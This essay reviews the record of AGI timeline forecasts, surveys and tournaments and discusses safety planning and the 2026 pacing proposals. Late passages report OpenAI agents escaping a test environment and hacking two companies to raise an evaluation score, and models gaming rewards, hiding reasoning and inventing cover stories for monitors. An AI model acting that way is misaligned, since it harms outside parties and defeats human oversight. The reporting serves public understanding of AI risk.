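Several of the early errors came from extrapolating from easy cases. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organisers found they could formalise a little of their informal understanding of language and abstraction, and concluded they could formalise all of it. It would have been just as plausible in 1955 to suppose that formal models had captured only the easiest parts. The same explanation fits the predictions that followed the 1954 translation demonstration and the minivan's 1995 drive across the United States. It doesn't fit Moravec's prediction, because he had no impressive demonstration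 to extrapolate from.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes a related mistake. When a program performs a task as well as a person, onlookers credit it with that person's general competence. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone could eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same label but couldn't answer either question. Today's models can answer both, but Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a high-school student could lead readers to make the same mistake.

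Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning takes a machine relatively little computation, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. Tasks that people find easy can therefore be very hard to automate. According to Armstrong and colleagues, nobody had yet noticed this when the Dartmouth organisers wrote their proposal.

People have kept making the error despite knowing about the paradox. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's 2023 article on AI forecasting, reports the median forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066. AI was proving such theorems by 2026 at the latest, which gives a delay ratio of no more than 0.2, but household robots still can't do chores reliably. The paradox explains why people get the order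 of abilities wrong, but it explains less about driverless cars, which managed ordinary driving early and still have trouble with unusual situations.

Relying on tests as a substitute for real work better explains the newest errors. Early researchers treated chess as a test of general intelligence, and people now use benchmarks similarly. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, the starting point for one of the AI 2027 models, have quick feedback and seldom run in parallel, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. If this explanation is right, test scores should rise roughly on schedule, but AI should become useful for real work later than predicted.

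People also have incentives, such as money and ambition, to promise early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer more or less anonymously. In three of seven comparisons, the survey's median date was 7 to 23 years later, and in the other four it was about the same. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at roughly a decade. Part of that difference must come from who chooses to speak publicly, so the effect of these incentives is probably smaller. They also can't explain why anonymous forecasters have recently predicted dates that were too late.

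### Ninety-five dated predictions

A handful of famous cases can't show how often such forecasts fail, so researchers have also collected larger samples. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. If someone predicted only a partial or a superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

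The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. This pattern counts against the forecasts, because the expected wait should have become shorter over the decades if the forecasters had been measuring real progress.

Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data don't support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Another theory is that forecasters choose twenty years because it is near enough to make their work seem relevant and too far away to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that experts should be bad at this task. Experts judge well when problems recur and they soon find out whether they were right, but nobody forecasting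 the first AGI has had that kind of practice.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' and amateurs' predictions were indistinguishable, rests on a mistake. It reported that 34% of experts and 39% of amateurs predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", rather than, say, a model or an argument, as a list of experts.

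As a result, Moravec, Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post and added that Grace could find it only because the data were public. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in 2014, and the error invalidates it there too.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and the groups did differ:

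| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong thought that every group except the last still favoured 10 to 25 years. But the tendency is weak among ordinary AI researchers and seems stronger among futurists and people working on AGI. The groups are tiny, though. AI Impacts counted only six futurists among those who had made predictions since 2000.

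The collection has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and statements that weren't about general AI, then added a few missing predictions, which left 65. The number of independent opinions is even smaller. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, one circle of futurists, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

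Collections of dated predictions also leave out early sceptics. The forum post *AI timeline predictions* explains that in the first decades of computing, people who doubted AI tended to call it impossible rather than give a date. Their absence makes the early years look more optimistic than they were.

The earliest dated predictions seem to have been unusually hopeful. All six from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version expected a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6). Later predictions look similar whether made before or after 2000, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so we wouldn't expect a large difference.

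### Surveys of researchers

Surveys include people who would never offer a date unprompted. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

By 2022, then, nearly three-fifths of them had proved too optimistic by most definitions. But only about a quarter shared the twenty-year horizon of Simon's 1960 forecast, so the field was more cautious than its most quotable members. Muehlhauser also concludes that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that AI researchers have promised general intelligence within twenty years ever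 since 1956.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey until 2005. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace, who had found the spreadsheet error, and her colleagues ran a larger series. They questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents said when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others said when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median dates for a 50% chance were:

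| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The wording changed the answer far more than seven years of progress did. Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and formed one on the spot, which would let small changes in wording have large effects. He points out that many of them had spent their careers on something like a new vision program and might never have thought about the question in those terms.

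The 13-year fall in the task date between 2022 and 2023 may still reflect a real change of opinion, because the wording was the same and ChatGPT had appeared in between. (*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives 2050 as the 2022 date, but also calls the change to 2047 a 13-year shift, which would require the 2022 date to be 2060.) Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their median date for the first general AI system even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

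The newest large survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), took place in April and May 2026 and covered AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events. The paper defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

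The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A rough calculation from the experts' published ranges, allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, moves their even-odds date to about 2057, almost thirty years later than Hassabis's forecast. Part of the difference may come from the question, which asks panellists to predict one another's opinions.

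### What happened to the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can grade the AGI forecasts yet, but Grace's surveys also asked about 32 smaller achievements. Alexander checked them in 2023 and found the 2016 answers remarkably good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The only one to miss the range the researchers were 90% sure of was beating the best human players of Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did.

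The 2022 survey used the same questions with a mostly new group of researchers from the same conferences, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

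Alexander's explanation resembles the theory of the comfortable distance. If people answer "about six years" for anything that sounds moderately hard, they will be right at one time and wrong at others. Someone who expects a result in 2022 should still say 2022 when asked again later, unless there is news, while someone who always answers "six years" will move the date by six years over six years. The predicted date for the median milestone moved by three years, halfway between the two. On this view the researchers of 2016 were partly lucky, because many moderately hard tasks were about six years away.

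The 2016 forecasts also look less accurate now than when Alexander checked them. The forecast that AI would prove new theorems in 2066 was still open then, but has since turned out to be about forty years too late. Even in 2023, the order in which researchers in 2022 had expected AI to reach milestones correlated only slightly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

### Tournaments and yearly forecasts

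In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
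| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same progress in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one mistake than four. But the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Climate specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

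Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Brooks had warned against extending trends, using the iPod as an example. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year between 2003 and 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod that year had 128, because customers had long had room for all their music. His example is a good reason to ask what drives a trend, but the tournament gives little support to the idea that experts can tell when a trend won't continue. Part of the rules' success came from questions about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

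Forecasts made for 2025 were better, at least for benchmarks. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
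| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some people answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so those two forecasts were easier than they look. The revenue figure was out of date when the survey opened, but Epoch AI thinks people would still have forecast well below $30 billion with a current one.

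Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of their roughly accurate benchmark forecasts would put us on track for 2030. But in the same survey, people who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so one year of scores can't show which group is right about general intelligence.

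Forecasters have continued to underestimate some kinds of progress. In the 2026 panel, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Experts have also disagreed widely about mathematics. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of experts on the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven math problems with a $1 million prize each) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

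### Test scores and practical use

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The evidence supports a slightly different version of the first half, since forecasters badly underestimated test scores in 2022 but were roughly right about them in 2025.

The best evidence that people overestimate AI's usefulness comes from biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either language models or only the internet, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory work. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared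 with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

The median forecaster had expected 27% of participants to finish with AI and 12% without. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology. The trial used models from mid-2025, and too few people finished for it to rule out a modest benefit. But it would very likely have detected a benefit as large as the forecasters expected.

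The AI Digest survey appears to contradict this. Its median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI infers that forecasters underestimated how much models can help untrained people. The trial seems to be better evidence of this, since it measured what novices managed to do in a laboratory, while the rating is a company's judgement about risk.

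Revenue is a stronger counterexample. The three companies' sales grew almost fivefold in 2025, and even a group that expected very rapid progress had forecast only about half the total. Sales that high suggest the products are useful, but customers may pay for a tool that saves time long before it can do the whole job without them. Forecasters could therefore underestimate sales and still expect AI to work alone sooner than it does, which would fit the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

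## Using the record for timelines and safety preparation

An estimate of when general intelligence will arrive needs two corrections if it is based on a list of remaining gaps. The list is probably incomplete, so the work will take longer than closing the listed gaps. But AI now does part of the research that closes gaps, so the work should go faster than it used to.

### Adjusting a gap list

Suppose a forecaster estimates how long each gap would take to close at the pace of research before AI helped much, and the estimates add up to 40 months. The forecaster then adds as much time again for unlisted gaps, which makes 80 months. If research now runs 1.7 times as fast as the estimates assumed, those 80 months of work take about 47:

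adjusted time = listed time × (1 + allowance for unlisted gaps) ÷ speed of research

40 × (1 + 1) ÷ 1.7 ≈ 47 months

The 40 months and the doubling are invented. The 1.7 is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI in November. Forty-seven months from December 2026 is November 2030.

Applying only the speed-up would give the forecaster 24 months and a date in late 2028, but this assumes that the list is complete, and in most of the cases since 1954 it was not. Applying only the allowance would give 80 months, or August 2033, which assumes that researchers get no help from AI before then. Both corrections apply to the same work, because AI can help close an unlisted gap once someone has found it.

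Nobody knows either number well, so it is worth trying others. The table gives the adjusted time in months.

| Allowance for unlisted gaps | Research 1.1 times as fast | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 24 | 14 |
| A quarter of the listed time | 45 | 29 | 17 |
| The same as the listed time | 73 | 47 | 28 |
| Twice the listed time | 109 | 71 | 41 |

The speeds of 1.1 and 2.9 are the ends of METR's estimated range for the acceleration at Anthropic, as reported by Lorica. A quarter is the largest allowance any AI 2027 forecaster made. The last row triples the original wait, which is closer to what happened to Simon and Lenat. The resulting dates range from February 2028 to January 2036, so the model is not very robust. Armstrong and colleagues point out that varying a model's inputs tests how robust it is more than whether it is right.

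If the forecaster based the 40 months on progress during 2026, the estimate already includes AI's help, and dividing by 1.7 counts it twice. Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this by giving all their estimates at the 2024 rate.

AI probably doesn't speed up work on every gap equally, either. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas several of the gaps that people making earlier claims missed, such as poor judgement and rare situations on the road, are hard to test quickly. If AI speeds up work only on the listed gaps, the total is 24 + 40 = 64 months, which ends in April 2032. But AI's contribution will probably keep growing, in which case even 47 months could be too long.

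The size of the allowance remains a matter of judgement. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that the forecasters adjusted their results after modelling because it is hard to consider every factor within a model. Lifland and Jurkovic report that Lifland's adjustment, which he added to the time he had already allowed for other gaps, moved his median from 2028 to 2030. This lengthened his expected wait but did not double it. Doubling the list is a larger correction than his, though much smaller than the older cases would suggest.

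### How far past failures count against today's claims

Someone could argue, without the arithmetic, that confident claims about AGI have failed for seventy years, so today's claims deserve little belief. Armstrong and colleagues call this reasoning the outside view, which means grouping a new case with older ones and predicting that it will turn out as they did. They cite evidence that it improves forecasts in at least some fields, but add that people rarely explain why the cases belong together.

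The long run of failed claims is weak evidence about how much longer AGI will take. If AGI has not arrived by now, every claim that it would arrive earlier had to fail, whether it is three years away or fifty. This is the argument's main weakness, and more cases would not fix it. The failures are better evidence that the claimants were usually far too sure they knew what was left to do.

Defenders of today's claims reply that current systems differ measurably from earlier ones. The same kind of neural network writes software, proves theorems and operates a desktop computer, whereas the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems. Forecasters predicted 2025 benchmark scores fairly well. AI also speeds up its own development, which none of the programs in the older cases did much.

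Careful measurement doesn't guarantee a sound forecast, since Newell, Shaw and Simon measured the Logic Theorist carefully and still inferred far too much from the results. AI's effect on research speed is a better reason to treat today's claims differently, because it speeds up the remaining work, whatever that turns out to be. Predictions that look credible can also fail. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's, but Dreyfus's turned out to be more reliable. The measurable differences between today's claims and earlier ones justify a speed above 1 and perhaps a smaller allowance for unlisted gaps, but not an allowance of zero, because none of them shows that anyone's list is complete.

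We also can't use the famous cases to work out how large the allowance should be. Suppose that 30 out of 100 claims fail, and that histories of AI mention half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. Someone reading those histories would find 15 failures and three or four successes, and would conclude that about 80% of such claims fail. Even the finding that unlisted gaps caused most of the delay in four out of six cases is weak. If unlisted and named gaps were equally likely to be the main cause, there would still be a 34% chance of unlisted gaps being the main cause in at least four of the six cases.

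A small sample of failures can show that a certain kind of error happens. For example, one minivan trip is enough to prove that driverless cars can seem nearly finished decades before the public can hail one. The cases also suggest questions to ask about a new claim, such as how closely the test resembles the promised job.

### Date-based and capability-based plans

A company that wants safeguards in place before AGI arrives can't rely on one forecast when reasonable inputs give anything from 2028 to 2036. It can still set a deadline, or decide in advance what to do when its models reach a certain measured capability.

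In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that a new team would solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. This meant working out how to get AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company thought such AI could arrive within the decade. The team would first build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person. The team would test its methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught them, then use vast amounts of computing power to have the AI do much of the remaining research.

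OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over the four years. It admitted that the goal was incredibly ambitious and success uncertain. To succeed, the team would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety that it had solved the problem. OpenAI also wrote that the work needed scientific breakthroughs, but nobody can plan when those will happen.

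The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, and reassigned about 25 people. Half a dozen sources told him that the team had never received close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said that nobody had explained whether the computing power would come in equal shares each year or mostly at the end. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman answered that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

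Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have mattered less over time, because the 20% was a share of the computing power the company had in July 2023. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computation was about tripling every year. If its computing power grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

The deadline is July 2027, so the delay ratio will be at least 0.9 at the end of 2026. OpenAI reviewed how it allocated computing power every quarter, and a deadline four years away gave managers little reason to favour the safety team in any one quarter.

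OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases safeguards on measured capabilities rather than on predictions of when those capabilities will arrive. If the company rates a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons as "high", it must have stronger safeguards in place before release. OpenAI gave that rating in 2025, which put the requirement into effect.

The rating may have come early, judging by that summer's laboratory trial with novices. But a cautious threshold should err on the early side, because unnecessary safeguards usually do much less harm than missing ones.

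A threshold is only useful if people can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's best estimate put Anthropic just below its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR quotes the company's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions make the threshold less useful as a trigger.

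The safeguards also have to be ready in time. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop, and models will need it once they can complete a month of work, or about 160 hours. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, they will double four times during development, so developers have to start when models can do 10-hour tasks. If AI made time horizons grow 1.7 times as fast without speeding up the safety work, developers would have to start when models could do roughly 1.5-hour tasks.

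Faster progress therefore requires an earlier trigger, when the models look much less dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 plan rightly started research well before anyone needed the results. A better plan would probably combine early, protected funding for research with capability thresholds that determine when restrictions begin.

### Preparing too early or too late

Safety preparation can waste time if it starts too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that it made little sense to propose slowing AI in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people significantly or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more useful to study. OpenAI's Superalignment team took a different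 view in 2023, and thought that researchers could already study many of the problems on the models they had.

Early rules can also cover the wrong systems. A government that regulated AI immediately in response to Simon's 1960 forecast would have written rules for handwritten search programs. Safety researchers whose predicted dates kept passing could also lose credibility and their audience, much as disappointment with the promises of the 1960s helped end most of the British government's support for AI research.

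Preparing too late could be far worse. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that slowing AI will require cooperation between companies and eventually governments. He thinks that without groundwork, they will either fail to cooperate or have to use much worse methods.

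If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of needing it is above 2%. Cheap precautions, such as letting outside evaluators into AI companies, can therefore make sense even to someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s. Halting all training would cost much more, so a higher probability or a greater loss is needed to justify it. Both calculations assume that the precaution works, which is often the hardest part to establish.

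Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people who would rather wait for a clear sign will not get one. He described an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did.

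According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and nothing will do the same for preparing for AGI. After each advance, experts will still be able to say that AGI is decades away, and they may be wrong even about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

### The 2026 proposals to slow development

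Something resembling an alarm came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training. Altman said people might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

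A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. According to the text in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for this purpose. OpenAI endorsed the idea. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people with quite different timelines could sign the letter.

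Amodei went further in September, when he said he wanted outside evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. By the end of the month the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

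On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, who said that models trained by trial and error were getting better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

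OpenAI told Mills that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources were anonymous, and Mills also reported that the models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field. Still, if the account is right, a safety plan that takes effect only at a model's release comes too late, because the company may have been using the model for months.

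On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and the overall pace of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

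Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Companies would agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

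The waiting period would delay research by much less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The table shows how much progress they would lose by waiting, measured in days of research at the new model's pace.

| Research speed with the old and new models, compared with no AI | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.7 times | 2 days | 11 days |
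| 1.7 and 5 times | 9 days | 59 days |

A wait therefore does little until a new model is much better than the last one, which is when a speed limit would matter most. The wait also gives evaluators time to find problems, which helps if the company acts on what they find.

Some critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. The first column of the table supports his view of the 14-day wait, at least when each model is only a little better than the last. Lifland and colleagues also favour an industry-wide pause, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that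 states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He objected to the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build small custom models cannot.

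Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. If the law covered those models too, Sacks would have a stronger case. Even if his suspicion about motives is right, a rule that helps Anthropic's business can still reduce a real danger.

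Yudkowsky's argument has held up only in part. The heads of the leading AI companies now publicly ask for limits, so worrying has become quite acceptable. But people still disagree about whether there is an emergency, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

If governments slow AI development, today's forecasts will be harder to judge. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their dates conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible. If AGI then arrived two years late because of mandatory waits, the forecast's delay ratio would look like a forecasting error, even if the forecasters had listed every gap correctly. A fair score would have to subtract any deliberate delay.
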